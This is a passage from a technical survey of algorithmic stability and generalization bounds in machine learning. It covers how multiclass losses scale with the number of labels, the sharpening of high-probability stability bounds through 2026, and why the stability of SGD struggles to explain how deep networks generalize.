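For cross-entropy, the slope of the loss in a wrong label's score is that label's probability, and the slope in the right label's score is minus the total probability of the wrong labels. The squares of these slopes add up to at most 2, so G = √2 for inputs of norm 1. The margin loss with ρ = 1 also has G = √2, because only the right label and the highest-scoring wrong label can have nonzero slopes, −1 and 1. The general value G = 2 covers the case where two labels have opposite feature vectors, but here the block vectors of two classes are at right angles. With B = 10 and a million examples, using √2 instead of 2 lowers the bound on the excess risk from 0.04 to 0.028.

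Other losses add up a penalty for every label. One-versus-all training sums K two-label losses, one per class. The sum can have a slope of size 1 in every score, so G can reach √K. The Weston and Watkins loss sums pairwise hinges. When all K − 1 margins are violated, it has slope 1 in each wrong label's score and −(K − 1) in the right label's score, so G = √(K(K−1)), or about K.

The table uses K = 100,000, B = 10, a million examples and features of norm 1:

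| Loss | G, one weight vector per class | Largest G, shared weights | Excess-risk bound, one weight vector per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.41 | 2 | 0.028 |
| Margin loss (largest hinge) | 1.41 | 2 | 0.028 |
| Top-5 hinge | 1.10 | 2 | 0.022 |
| One-versus-all sum | 316 | 100,000 | 6.3 |
| Sum of pairwise hinges | 100,000 | 200,000 | 2,000 |

The top-5 hinge averages the five largest hinge terms, so it penalises a predictor when the right label is not safely among the five highest scores. The class-wide bound of Lei and colleagues for the top-k hinge contains √(K/k), so the bound is about 7 for k = 5. It becomes independent of K only if k grows in proportion to K. At k = 10,000 the bound is 0.21, but the loss then only measures whether the right label is among the 10,000 highest scores.

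The bound of 6.3 for the one-versus-all sum applies to predictors of norm 10. These cannot bring the loss below about 96,800, compared with 100,000 when all weights are zero, because their K scores together have a Euclidean length of at most 10. To answer all K questions with a margin of 1, a predictor needs K scores of size at least 1, and hence B of at least √K. At B = √K, the bound is 2K/√n, or 200. A misclassified example has a one-versus-all hinge loss of at least 2, so guaranteeing an error rate of 10% with this bound would take 10^12 examples.

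These values of G are worst cases. With the logistic loss for each question, every slope is at most its own loss term, so the gradient norm is at most the total loss. If training brings the total loss on an example to 0.05, the gradient norm there is at most 0.05 for any K. Bounds that replace G with the training loss, like those of Lei and Ying for SGD, can benefit from this, but uniform stability cannot because it takes the worst case over datasets.

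A loss can also avoid dependence on K by ignoring the scores of the wrong labels. Lei and colleagues analysed a method, due to Jenssen and colleagues, that forces the K scores to add up to zero and penalises only a low score for the right label. For this loss, G is at most 1, and even the class-wide bound, 0.05 for the running values, contains no K. However, a small value of this loss does not guarantee a low error rate when there are more than two labels. For example, if the right label scores 1 and two wrong labels score 1.5 and −2.5, the scores add up to zero and the hinge loss max(0, 1 − 1) is zero, yet a wrong label has the highest score.

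### The norm that many labels need

B depends on what the reference predictor has to do. Suppose each class has one weight vector, inputs have norm at most 1, and every label y has some input x_y on which its score exceeds the average score of the other labels by m. Let w̄ be the mean of the K class vectors.

1. Adding up the K − 1 leads on x_y gives K(w_y − w̄)·x_y ≥ (K − 1)m.
2. Since x_y has norm at most 1, ‖w_y − w̄‖ ≥ m(K − 1)/K.
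3. Subtracting the mean from a set of vectors never increases the sum of their squared lengths. So B² ≥ Σ_y ‖w_y − w̄‖² ≥ m²(K − 1)²/K.

B is therefore at least m(K − 1)/√K, or about m√K. For a margin of 1 and 100,000 labels, this lower bound is about 316, which is the norm of 100,000 class vectors of length 1. Applied to a subset of the labels, the same inequality shows that a predictor of norm 10 can give a margin of 1 to at most 101 labels. The bound of 0.028 thus compares the trained predictor with reference predictors that can reach that margin on only about a hundred of the 100,000 labels.

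With G = √2 and B = √K, the bound on the excess risk becomes

2√2·√(K/n).

With 100,000 labels and a million examples, this is 0.89. Reducing it to 0.1 takes 80 million examples, or 800 per label. A value of 0.89 is almost useless for the margin loss, since a predictor with all weights zero has a loss of 1.

The same numbers hold for cross-entropy, but class vectors of norm 1 are far too short for it. All scores lie between −1 and 1, so the cross-entropy with 100,000 labels is at least 9.5, compared with 11.5 for zero weights. To reach a cross-entropy of 0.1, the correct label's score must lead the others by about 13.8 on average. For every label to reach this lead on at least one input, B must be at least 4,350. The bound is then 12.3, which is worse than the loss with zero weights, and lowering it to 0.1 takes 15 billion examples.

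Norm-based bounds for neural networks have the same hidden dependence on the number of classes, K. The main bound in *Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks* (2019) contains K explicitly only in a logarithm, but it also contains the norm of the last layer's weight matrix. If each class has a row of norm about *a*, the matrix has norm about √K·*a*. An earlier bound by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky used the sum of the row norms, which is about K·*a*.

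Some growth with K is unavoidable here. Suppose K orthogonal inputs of norm 1 are randomly paired with K labels, one each. A predictor of norm √K classifies every input correctly with a margin of 1, but no algorithm can guess the label of an input it has not seen. If the inputs are equally likely, an error rate of 10% requires about 2.3 examples per label, or 230,000 for K = 100,000. The stability bound requires many more examples, but the number must still grow in proportion to K.

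Real label frequencies are uneven, which lowers the guaranteed risk. Suppose a label's frequency is proportional to 1 divided by its rank, as is roughly true of words. A reference predictor can then use unit class vectors for the J most common labels and zero vectors for the rest. If the rare labels' inputs are at right angles to those unit vectors, each of these inputs has a margin loss of 1. With J = 3,400, the common labels make up 72% of the data. The reference then has a loss of 0.28, and the stability bound adds 0.16 because B is only 58. The guaranteed risk is 0.44, about half the 0.89 obtained when the reference covers all 100,000 labels.

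The inequality for B does not apply when labels share weights. If one feature measures how well a candidate translation matches the input according to a dictionary, a weight of 1 on that feature may be enough to separate the correct translation from all the other candidates. B then depends on how good the features are and may not depend on K at all.

### Gradient descent without a penalty

*Multiclass Loss Geometry Matters for Generalization of Gradient Descent in Separable Classification* (Schliserman and Koren, 2025) studies a case with no preset B or λ. Full-batch gradient descent starts from zero and takes T steps on the unpenalized training loss. The data are separable, meaning that some weight matrix of norm at most 1 scores the correct label at least γ higher than every other label on every input that can occur. All inputs have norm at most 1, and the loss shrinks to zero as the correct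 label's lead over the others grows.

The result depends on how the loss behaves as a function of the K − 1 leads, which the paper calls the loss's template. For cross-entropy, the template is smooth in the ℓ∞ sense: a change in the leads alters its slopes by an amount that depends only on the largest change in any lead. With step size 1/12, the expected population loss after T steps is at most of order

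1/(γ²T) + 1/(γ²n),

up to logarithms, including logarithms of K. Other losses with equally fast decay are smooth only in the Euclidean sense, such as a sum over wrong labels of a decaying function of each lead. For them the bound is K times larger, and the step size has to shrink like 1/K.

The steps are shorter because raising the right label's score changes all K − 1 leads at once. When the loss sums over the leads, the curvatures of its terms add up, so steps longer than order 1/K can overshoot. Cross-entropy weights the wrong labels by their probabilities, which add up to at most 1, so its curvature stays bounded.

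Schliserman and Koren also proved that the factor K is unavoidable for Euclidean smoothness. Their example has three inputs, all with label 1. Two are common, and the third has probability 1/n, so it is missing from the training data more than a third of the time. Fitting the rarer of the two common inputs forces one weight up to order 1/γ. The third input has a negative value in that coordinate, so the correct label scores far below the wrong ones on it. The K − 1 wrong labels receive identical updates, so the loss sums K − 1 copies of the same hard two-label problem, and the expected loss is of order K/(γ²n).

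The misclassification rate in this example does not grow with K. Once training has fitted the common inputs, the predictor errs only on the third input, which occurs with probability 1/n. The loss on that input does grow with K, much as in Zhang's analysis of the pairwise hinges. The lower bound is a good reason to avoid summed losses, but it does not show that gradient descent makes more errors when there are more labels.

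The cross-entropy bound depends only logarithmically on K for a fixed γ, but γ can itself shrink as K grows. The separating matrix has norm at most 1, so if every label occurs in the data, the inequality for B limits γ to about 1/√K. For 100,000 labels, γ is at most 0.0032, and 1/(γ²n) is at least 0.1 for a million examples. The bound also contains the square of ln(KT), which multiplies this by about 640 when T = n. In the lower-bound example only one label ever occurs, so γ can be as large as 1/8 for any K.

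A slowly decaying loss also makes the bound depend on K. To keep the total loss small, each of the reference's leads must be large enough that its term is about 1/K of the total. For a total of 0.1 and 100,000 labels, the lead must be 13.8 if the terms decay like e^(−lead), and 1,000 if they decay like 1/lead². The general bound contains the square of the lead, which is about 5,000 times larger with the slower decay. Schliserman and Koren contrast their results with work by Ravi and colleagues, who found that all losses with exponential tails behave alike after infinitely long training.

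The proof uses Rademacher complexity, not stability. It shows that gradient descent stays within a distance of order ln(KT)/γ from zero, then applies a bound that holds for all predictors within that distance with low training loss. The argument covers any gradient method that ends with small weights and a small training loss. Uniform stability with the worst-case slope would give a bound of 2G²ηT/n, which for cross-entropy with step size 1/12 is T/(3n). At T = n this is 1/3 for every n, while the bound of Schliserman and Koren falls like 1/n.

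### Several labels per input

A common method for multi-label learning fits all the labels of an input at once, with a squared error summed over the labels. Kou, Wang and Qian (2026), in *ProML*, applied uniform stability to a method of this kind that inserts an adjustable target between the predictions and the observed labels. Solving for the target is equivalent to multiplying the squared error by a factor s between 0 and 1, which makes the penalties stronger relative to the error.

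With K labels, the slope of this loss is at most s√K, provided that every prediction lies between 0 and 1, which a linear predictor does not ensure. For full-batch gradient descent, the stability bound is then

2s²K·(sum of the step sizes)/n.

G² therefore includes the label count K, so the stability bound grows linearly with K. The Rademacher bound in the same paper is also linear in K. One of the paper's benchmark datasets has 174 labels and 502 pieces of music, and another has 6 labels and 593 pieces. With s = 1/2 and step sizes that add up to 1, the stability bound is 0.17 for the first and 0.005 for the second.

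Much of this growth comes from measuring the loss as a sum over K labels. If training uses the summed loss but we measure the average loss per label at test time, the test slope is s/√K. The product of the training and test slopes is then s², and the bound becomes 2s²/n times the sum of the step sizes, with no factor of K. This bound is informative when a good share of the labels apply to each input. With 100,000 labels of which three are correct, a predictor that answers 0 for every label already has an average loss below 0.000015, so a bound must be smaller than that to be informative.

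The theorem does not quite cover the algorithm that Kou and colleagues ran. Their proof averages the loss over the n examples, but the algorithm follows the gradient of the sum, so replacing an example moves the weights n times as far per step as the proof assumes. The bound then loses its factor of 1/n and shrinks with more data only because the summed loss requires smaller steps. The proof also holds the sparsity weights fixed, while the algorithm recomputes them from the data at every step. It also assumes that the penalty built from label correlations is convex. With two labels, that penalty is proportional to w₁·w₂, which is not convex, so the proof works only if the other terms of the objective are curved enough to compensate.

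## From average to high-probability guarantees, 2002 to 2026

The label-free bounds that Zhang proved in 2004 and Mustafa and colleagues in 2021 hold on average over training sets. In practice we train on only one set, and the generalization gap on that set may be far from the average. For example, an algorithm whose gap is +0.5 on half of all training sets and −0.5 on the other half has an average gap of zero. Markov's inequality, the usual way to turn an average into a probability bound, does not work for the gap because it requires a quantity that is never negative, as Feldman and Vondrák (2019) point out in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*.

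Markov's inequality applies to the excess risk over the best possible predictor, which is never negative, but the resulting bound is weak. If the average excess risk is at most 0.04, the inequality guarantees only that the excess risk is at most 4 with probability at least 99%, while a predictor with all weights zero has a margin loss of 1. The bound gets worse when people train many times and keep the run with the lowest training error, because the guarantee then has to hold for all the runs at once. With Markov's inequality, a hundred runs make the bound a hundred times larger. If the bound depends on the failure probability δ only through ln(1/δ), a hundred runs add only 4.6 to the logarithm.

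### The first high-probability bound

Suppose from here on that the loss lies between 0 and M. Bousquet and Elisseeff's argument of 2002 treats the gap as a function of n independent examples. Replacing one example changes the population risk by at most ε, the training loss on each of the other examples by at most ε, and the loss on the replaced example by at most M. The gap therefore changes by at most 2ε + M/n. McDiarmid's inequality extends Hoeffding's from averages to any function that no single variable can change by more than c. Such a function exceeds its mean by t with probability at most exp(−2t²/(nc²)). The mean of the gap is at most ε, so with probability at least 1 − δ

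gap ≤ ε + (2ε√n + M/√n) · √(ln(1/δ)/2).

The term with M is ordinary sampling error, which even a fixed predictor has. The stability term is about √n times larger than the bound on the average. At ε = GB/√n, the best choice for the average, ε√n equals GB for every n. For the running values and δ = 1%, the bound is 61, although the loss is capped at 1, and more data does not lower it. A stronger penalty makes ε smaller, but the best compromise gives an excess risk that falls only as n^(−1/4).

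### From √n to ln n

In *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, Feldman and Vondrák (2018) lowered the stability term to order √(Mε ln(1/δ)). Their 2019 paper contains a short argument that shows where the square root comes from, given here for M = 1. Divide the examples into blocks of m. The gap is the average of the gaps on the blocks, so its typical size is at most the average of their typical sizes. If we hold everything outside a block fixed, McDiarmid's inequality for the m examples inside gives a typical size of about ε√m + 1/√m. The best block size is m = 1/ε, which gives 2√ε. For ε = 0.02, blocks of 50 examples give 0.28.

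The 2018 paper also proved that the average squared gap is at most of order ε² + M²/n, which suggested that the true dependence on ε is linear. A year later Feldman and Vondrák obtained a linear term with extra logarithms, ε ln n · ln(n/δ), by applying the idea of smaller datasets recursively. Their result confirmed a conjecture by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues that regularised risk minimisation has excess risk of order 1/√n with high probability, up to logarithms.

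Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, shortened the proof and reduced the stability term to ε ln n · ln(1/δ). They first turned the learning problem into a question about a sum. For each example zᵢ, train on the dataset in which a fresh example takes its place, and subtract the loss at zᵢ from the population risk. Let gᵢ be the average of this difference over the fresh example. Three facts then hold:

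- With the other examples fixed, gᵢ averages to zero over zᵢ, because the predictor has not seen zᵢ.
- Changing any other example changes gᵢ by at most 2ε.
- The sum of all the gᵢ differs from n times the gap by at most 2εn.

Bounding the sum is hard because every gᵢ depends on all the examples. Bousquet and colleagues removed this dependence in stages, over blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 examples, up to n. Each doubling adds a term of order εn, and reaching n takes about log₂ n doublings (20 for a million examples), so the bound has a factor of ln n. They asked whether this factor could be removed.

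### The proof without the logarithm

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, removed it in August 2026. They bound all the stages at once:

1. Split off the independent terms. Let ζᵢ be the average of gᵢ over every example except zᵢ. It depends on zᵢ alone, so the ζᵢ are independent, with mean zero and size at most M. Their sum behaves like ordinary sampling error.
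2. Centre the rest. The remainder hᵢ = gᵢ − ζᵢ averages to zero over zᵢ with the others fixed, and also over the others with zᵢ fixed. It contains only interactions between examples.
3. Pass to random signs. Draw a second copy of every example, and let a coin σᵢ = ±1 decide which of the two copies enters the training set. Once the pairs are fixed, only the coins are random. Half the change that coin i makes to hᵢ has the form σᵢqᵢ, where qᵢ depends only on the other coins. Fixing the pairs can give qᵢ a nonzero mean, which the proof subtracts and bounds separately with McDiarmid's inequality.
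4. Show that large sums are exponentially unlikely. For this it is enough that the average of exp(t|Σσᵢqᵢ|) stays below a constant when t is a small multiple of 1/(nε). The main part of this average is the mean of the product of all the factors 1 + σᵢaᵢ, where aᵢ is a small multiple of qᵢ.

The mean in step 4 is the expected number of sign vectors that a certain random map leaves in place. To define the map, we draw a threshold uᵢ between −1 and 1 for every i, and send each vector x of n signs to the vector whose i-th sign is + if uᵢ ≤ aᵢ(x) and − otherwise. The map leaves x in place with probability equal to the product of the terms (1 + xᵢaᵢ(x))/2, and adding up these probabilities over all 2ⁿ sign vectors gives the mean.

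If every aᵢ is zero, the expected number of fixed vectors is 1. In general, if the map fixes x, it can also fix a vector y that differs from x in s signs only if s separate thresholds each fall between the corresponding aᵢ(x) and aᵢ(y). Stability makes each of those intervals short, of order s/n. The probabilities that each such y is also fixed sum to less than 2 for every n, so the expected number of fixed vectors is at most a constant, with no factor of ln n.

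The result is a bound on every moment of the gap of order p ≥ 2:

(E|gap|^p)^(1/p) ≤ 33pε + M√(2p/n).

Markov's inequality does apply to |gap|^p. With p = ln(1/δ), it shows that the gap exceeds e ≈ 2.72 times the right side with probability at most δ. With high probability, then, the gap is at most of order

ε ln(1/δ) + M√(ln(1/δ)/n).

The table follows the stability term through these papers for ε = 20/√n, M = 1 and δ = 1%, with all constant factors set to 1:

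| Bound | Stability term | n = 10^6 | n = 10^12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | ε√(n ln(1/δ)) | 43 | 43 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2018 | √(ε ln(1/δ)) | 0.30 | 0.0096 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | ε ln n · ln(n/δ) | 5.1 | 0.018 |
| Bousquet and colleagues, 2019 | ε ln n · ln(1/δ) | 1.3 | 0.0025 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026 | ε ln(1/δ) | 0.09 | 0.00009 |

At a million examples the 2018 formula is smaller than both of the 2019 ones, although it shrinks more slowly.

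### Stable algorithms that reach the bound

Liu and Lu (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, constructed stable algorithms whose generalization gap is of order ε + M/√n with constant probability. This does not show how the gap must grow as δ shrinks. Bousquet and colleagues had found functions gᵢ whose sum grows like ln(1/δ), but the functions' values can be of order nε, which is too large for a loss with a fixed upper bound.

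Also in August 2026, Dewasurendra's *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* settled the question with a single learning problem whose loss stays between 0 and M. For every δ from 1/e down to an exponentially small value, the generalization gap in this problem is, with probability at least δ, at least a constant times the smaller of M and ε ln(1/δ) + M√(ln(1/δ)/n). In November, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen proved the same result with a similar construction that is easier to describe.

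In their problem, every example carries a huge number of features, each of which is + or − with equal probability. For each feature, the algorithm counts the + signs in the training set and ignores the feature unless more than three quarters of the examples have a +. For each + above that threshold, it lowers the loss by ε/2, up to a limit, at every point where the feature is +. Replacing one example changes a count by at most one, so it changes the loss by at most ε/2, however many features there are. (Two further terms in the loss supply the rest of the bound.)

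Suppose exactly one feature passes the threshold, by r examples. That feature is + on at least three quarters of the training set but on only half of new data, so the gap grows by at least εr/8. There are enough features for this to happen with probability at least 1/(64 · 8^(r−1)). Each additional ε/8 of gap makes the event at most eight times less likely, which gives the ln(1/δ) dependence.

The upper and lower bounds match in form, but their constants differ by a factor of more than 20,000. The construction behind the lower bound is also artificial, with a number of features exponential in n. It shows that no bound using only ε and M can improve on the formula. Dewasurendra concludes that a sharper guarantee for a particular training method must use some other property, such as curvature.

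### What this means for the number of labels

For regularised risk minimisation with the margin loss, ε is at most GB/√n = 2κB/(ρ√n) for any K. As with the average bounds, the proof needs training on the uncapped loss, while the guarantee concerns the loss capped at M, the largest task loss. Inserting ε into the 2026 bound shows that, for δ below about 13%, with probability at least 1 − δ

capped risk ≤ capped training loss + 180 κB ln(1/δ)/(ρ√n) + 4M√(ln(1/δ)/n).

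The formula contains neither K nor the number of weights, and it limits the task loss on new data too.

In 2021, Mustafa and colleagues asked whether the logarithm of K, the number of labels, is essential in their high-probability bound. It is not essential for stable algorithms, although a bound that covers every predictor in the class cannot avoid it in general. The tools to show this for stable algorithms already existed in 2021. The 2019 bound of Bousquet and colleagues contains ln n but not K, and even the 2002 bound does not depend on K when the penalty is stronger, though its rate is then slower, at n^(−1/4).

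The constants are large. With δ = 1%, the stability term is e × 33 × 4.6 × ε, or about 413ε. With the running values, this is 8.3, although the loss never exceeds 1. Since ε = 20/√n, the term falls below 0.1 only after about 7 billion examples. In their November paper, *Algorithmic Stability I*, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen lowered the constant from 33 to 31, which reduces the number of examples needed to about 6 billion.

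At this confidence level, a cruder method, Chebyshev's inequality, gives a much tighter bound. The November paper also bounds the root-mean-square gap by 2ε + √(4ε² + M²/n), which is about 4ε here. By Chebyshev's inequality, the gap exceeds ten times that value with probability at most 1%. The stability term is then 40ε, which is 0.8 at a million examples and 0.1 at 64 million. Chebyshev's bound grows like 1/√δ as the failure probability δ shrinks, so the logarithmic bound is smaller only when δ is below about 1 in 60,000.

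A stronger penalty also helps, because λ = 0.0004 was the best choice for the average, not for 99% confidence. With λ = 0.0025, ε is 0.0032, the gap is at most 0.13, and the penalty adds 0.125. The training loss of a reference predictor of norm 10, whose margin loss never exceeds 21, is within 0.03 of its expected value. Therefore, with probability at least 98%, the capped risk after a million examples is at most 0.29 above the uncapped risk of the reference, whether there are ten labels or 10^90. The corresponding bound on the average is 0.04.

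Cross-entropy requires one more step because its upper bound M depends on K. For a predictor of norm 10 with κ = 1, the loss can be as large as about 20 + ln K, or 31.5 for 100,000 tokens. Capping the loss at ln 2 solves this too. If a wrong label scores at least as high as the right one, the right label's probability is at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy is at least ln 2. The capped loss divided by ln 2 is therefore at least the error rate, and it is at most 1 for any K.

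### Training with random draws

The output of SGD depends on the training set and on the random order in which it draws examples, called the seed. Hardt and colleagues averaged the change in loss over seeds. The high-probability theorems apply directly to that average, but they then bound only the generalization gap averaged over seeds. That average can be zero even if the gap is +0.5 for half the seeds and −0.5 for the rest.

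Requiring stability for every seed is too strict, since some seed draws the replaced example at every step. Feldman and Vondrák showed that the stability of SGD on smooth losses is close to its average for nearly all seeds. In one pass over a million examples, the most frequent example appears about nine times, while the average is one. With η = 0.005, ε is then 0.36 instead of 0.04. Over a hundred passes, the most frequent example appears about 150 times, or 1.5 times the average, so randomness increases ε by a smaller factor as training gets longer. Bassily and colleagues also proved stability for nearly every seed on nonsmooth losses with a constant step size.

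It was unclear whether such a result holds for step sizes that decay during training. Yuan and Li (2023), in *L2-Uniform Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms*, therefore used a condition between the two, which limits the root-mean-square change in loss over seeds. For one pass of SGD on a smooth loss, the number of times the replaced example comes up has a root mean square of √2, so ε rises only from 0.04 to 0.057. With high probability over the training set, Yuan and Li then bound the average over seeds of the *absolute* gap, so gaps of opposite sign cannot cancel. Their stability term still contains ln n.

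To get a guarantee for a single trained model, one can run the algorithm several times on part of the data and keep the run whose training loss is closest to its loss on the rest. Each run has at least a 50% chance of a generalization gap no more than twice the average, so 11 runs are enough for 99% confidence. This is a useful theorem about the algorithm, but it is an odd way to certify a model. Hoeffding's inequality alone gives the error rates of all 11 models to within 0.02 if 10,000 examples are held out, with no assumption about stability.

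Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen's November paper removes both the ln n and the need for extra runs. They treat the loss at a point as a vector with one component for each seed. The length of this vector is the root-mean-square loss over seeds, so Yuan and Li's condition becomes ordinary uniform stability for vectors. Their concentration theorem holds for vectors of any dimension, even infinite, with constants independent of the dimension. With high probability over the training set, the root-mean-square gap over seeds is at most of order ε ln(1/δ) + M√(ln(1/δ)/n). By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1% of seeds have a gap more than ten times this bound. A bound that is also logarithmic in the failure probability over seeds still requires repeated runs or stability for nearly every seed.

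### Faster rates under strong convexity

Any general bound on the generalization gap contains the sampling term M/√n, no matter how stable the algorithm is. The excess risk can be smaller because it compares two predictors on the same distribution, so much of the noise cancels.

Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)*, used this for losses that are G-Lipschitz and strongly convex with parameter λ. Let w* be the best predictor and r the excess risk of w. Strong convexity puts w within √(2r/λ) of w*, so their losses differ by at most G√(2r/λ) on any example. The noise in comparing them on n examples is therefore of order G√(r/(λn)). If this noise causes the excess risk, r is at most of that order, and solving for r gives G²/(λn). In 2009, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who had proved this rate on average, asked whether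 it also holds with high probability. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy proved that it does up to a factor of ln n, and Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen removed that factor in November 2026. Their bound for exact minimisers is 1310 G² ln(e²/δ)/(λn), and it does not require the loss to be bounded above.

The last point matters for regularised risk minimisation, because it makes the cap on the margin loss unnecessary. Count the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² as part of each example's loss. The new loss is strongly convex, and the minimiser has norm at most G/λ, because the slope of the penalty there has to balance a slope of at most G. Within that distance of zero the new loss is 2G-Lipschitz. Adding the cost of the penalty for a reference predictor u of norm B gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

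R(w) ≤ R(u) + (λ/2)B² + 5240 G² ln(e²/δ)/(λn),

with the uncapped margin loss on both sides. The best λ again shrinks like 1/√n, and the excess risk is then at most about 102·GB√(ln(e²/δ)/n), which contains neither K nor M. For the running values and δ = 1% it is 5.3, and it falls to 0.1 at about 2.8 billion examples. It grows only like √(ln(1/δ)), slower than the optimal bound for stable algorithms in general, because it also uses strong convexity and a penalty chosen to suit δ.

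## Neural networks and language models, 2016 to 2026

The stability bounds for regularised risk minimisation and for repeated passes of SGD need convexity, and a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights. For example, a network with one weight in each of two layers, u and v, can give the input x = 1 the score uv. With the loss max(0, 1 − uv), the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have loss 0, but their midpoint, (0, 0), has loss 1.

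### Waiting for the example that differs

With a smooth convex loss, a gradient step on a shared example never pushes two runs of SGD apart. Without convexity, smoothness guarantees only that a step of size η multiplies their distance by at most 1 + ηβ. Over T steps this factor can reach e^(ηβT), which is e^5000 for β = 1, η = 0.005 and one pass over a million examples. Hardt and colleagues limited the damage with step sizes of at most c/t at step t, so that the growth is only a power of T. They also used the fact that SGD usually takes many steps before it first draws the example on which the two datasets differ. The proof assumes a G-Lipschitz, β-smooth loss between 0 and 1:

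1. Choose a step t₀. The probability that SGD draws the differing example in its first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n, and in that case the final losses differ by at most 1.
2. Otherwise the two runs are identical at step t₀. After that, step t multiplies the distance by at most 1 + βc/t and, with probability 1/n, adds up to 2cG/t.
3. Any distance added at step t grows by a factor of at most (T/t)^(βc) by the end, because 1/(t+1) + … + 1/T is at most ln(T/t). Adding up the contributions of all steps after t₀ gives an expected final distance of at most (2G/(βn))·(T/t₀)^(βc).
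4. Multiplying by G turns distance into loss, so ε ≤ t₀/n + (2G²/(βn))·(T/t₀)^(βc).

With q = βc and the best choice of t₀, this becomes

ε ≤ (1 + 1/q) · (2cG²)^(1/(q+1)) · T^(q/(q+1)) / n.

(The published version has n − 1 instead of n.) The formula does not contain K, and G need not grow with K either. By the same averaging argument as for linear scores, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the last layer's input is at most twice as long as the longest row of that layer.

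The difficulty is how large G and β are in practice. Kuzborskij and Lampert (2018), in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained a small convolutional network with 18,000 weights on MNIST and recorded the largest slope and curvature along the way, about 79 for G and 1,692 for β. Putting these into the formula with 60,000 examples gives:

| c | Sum of step sizes in one pass | Bound after one pass | Passes until the bound exceeds 1 |
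|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0012 | 0.0007 | about 10^22 |
| 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.068 | 72 |
| 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.98 | 1.02 |

For c = 0.001, the best waiting time t₀ is about 2,600 steps, which gives a bound of 0.068 after one pass. With t₀ = 1 the bound would be about 15,000. But even this case allows very little training, because the step sizes over all 72 passes add up to 0.016, less than two steps at a constant step size of 0.01. For larger c the bound approaches T/n, which is just an upper bound on the probability that SGD has drawn the differing example.

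Hardt and colleagues also showed how common training techniques help. Weight decay, as the squared-norm penalty is usually called in deep learning, replaces β with β − λ, but a λ of 0.001 barely changes a β of 1,692. Gradient clipping limits how far one example can move the weights, but not how much a given movement changes the loss.

### Networks that fit random labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) raised a more basic objection by training standard image networks on true labels and then on random ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, an Inception network with 1.6 million weights reached 100% training accuracy in both cases. Its test accuracy was 86% with true labels and 10% with random ones, so the generalization gap was 14 and 90 percentage points respectively. The architecture, optimiser and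 settings were the same, and training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95% of about a million random labels.

Uniform stability takes the worst case over all datasets, including those with random labels. An algorithm with a generalisation gap of 0.9 on random labels therefore has an ε of at least 0.9, measured with a loss of 1 per error. The bound for the true labels uses the same ε, although the gap there is only 0.14. With K classes, any method that memorises random labels has an ε of at least 1 − 1/K. Hardt and Recht, who had proved the SGD theorem with Singer, also co-wrote the random-label paper, and their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* repeats the conclusion that uniform stability cannot explain why large deep models generalise.

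The objection applies only to methods that can memorise. Regularised risk minimisation with the running values has ε = 0.02 whatever the labels are. If the labels are drawn at random from ten classes, every predictor errs at least 90% of the time on new data, so this method's average margin loss on the training data stays above 0.88. A small ε rules out memorisation, so the networks in the experiment, which did memorise, did not have a small ε.

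Weight decay did not account for the networks' small generalization gap on true labels. With randomly cropped training images, Inception's test accuracy was 89.05% with weight decay and 89.31% without it. Inception also fitted random labels with weight decay, although AlexNet did not.

When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the generalization gap grew steadily with the share they randomised. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, used this as a test for theories. A good bound should increase with label noise, as the true error does, but a bound that ignores the labels stays the same.

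### Letting the data into the bound

Kuzborskij and Lampert therefore used on-average stability, which averages over datasets drawn from the true distribution. For non-convex losses and step sizes c/t their bound is

(1 + 1/(cγ)) · (2cG²)^(1/(1+cγ)) · (R·T)^(cγ/(1+cγ)) / n,

where R is the expected population risk of the trained network. The number γ replaces β. It is never larger than β, up to logarithms, and it depends on the average curvature at the initial weights, the risk there and the noise in the gradients. Starting from a flat region with low risk therefore gives a better guarantee, which the paper proposes as a way to choose among pretrained models.

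The bound now depends on the labels through R. If R is 0.9 for random labels and 0.14 for true ones, and cγ is 1.7, the bound is about 3.2 times larger for random labels. The measured gap is also larger for random labels, but by a factor of 6.4. The theorem also covers at most one pass over the data, while the networks of Zhang and colleagues began to fit random labels only after several passes.

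In the MNIST experiment this bound was about ten times smaller than that of Hardt and colleagues, and smaller still when training started from pretrained weights. But the experiment used c = 0.001, which is more than the theorem allows. The theorem requires c to be at most 1/β, or 0.0006 here, and a further condition lowers the limit to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The largest slope seen in one training run is also only an estimate of G, since another dataset could produce a larger slope.

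An October 2026 paper computes a valid bound instead of estimating the constants. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, use a method called Abstract Gradient Training, which runs the training algorithm on ranges of numbers:

1. For a given k, the method computes a set that contains the final weights for every dataset that differs from the observed one in at most k examples.
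2. The range of the loss over this set, at a given test point, limits how much replacing examples can change the loss there.
3. Let ε(S*) be the stability at a dataset S* that differs from the observed one in k examples. Multiply it by e^(−k/√n) and take the largest value over all S*. Call the result B*.
4. Replacing one example changes ln B* by at most 1/√n, so McDiarmid's inequality keeps the observed ln B* close to its average. With probability 99%, the expected generalization gap is then at most 5.2 times the observed B*.

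If ε is at most C/n for every dataset, the bound is 5.2·C/n. If ε grows in proportion to the number of replaced examples, the bound falls like 1/√n.

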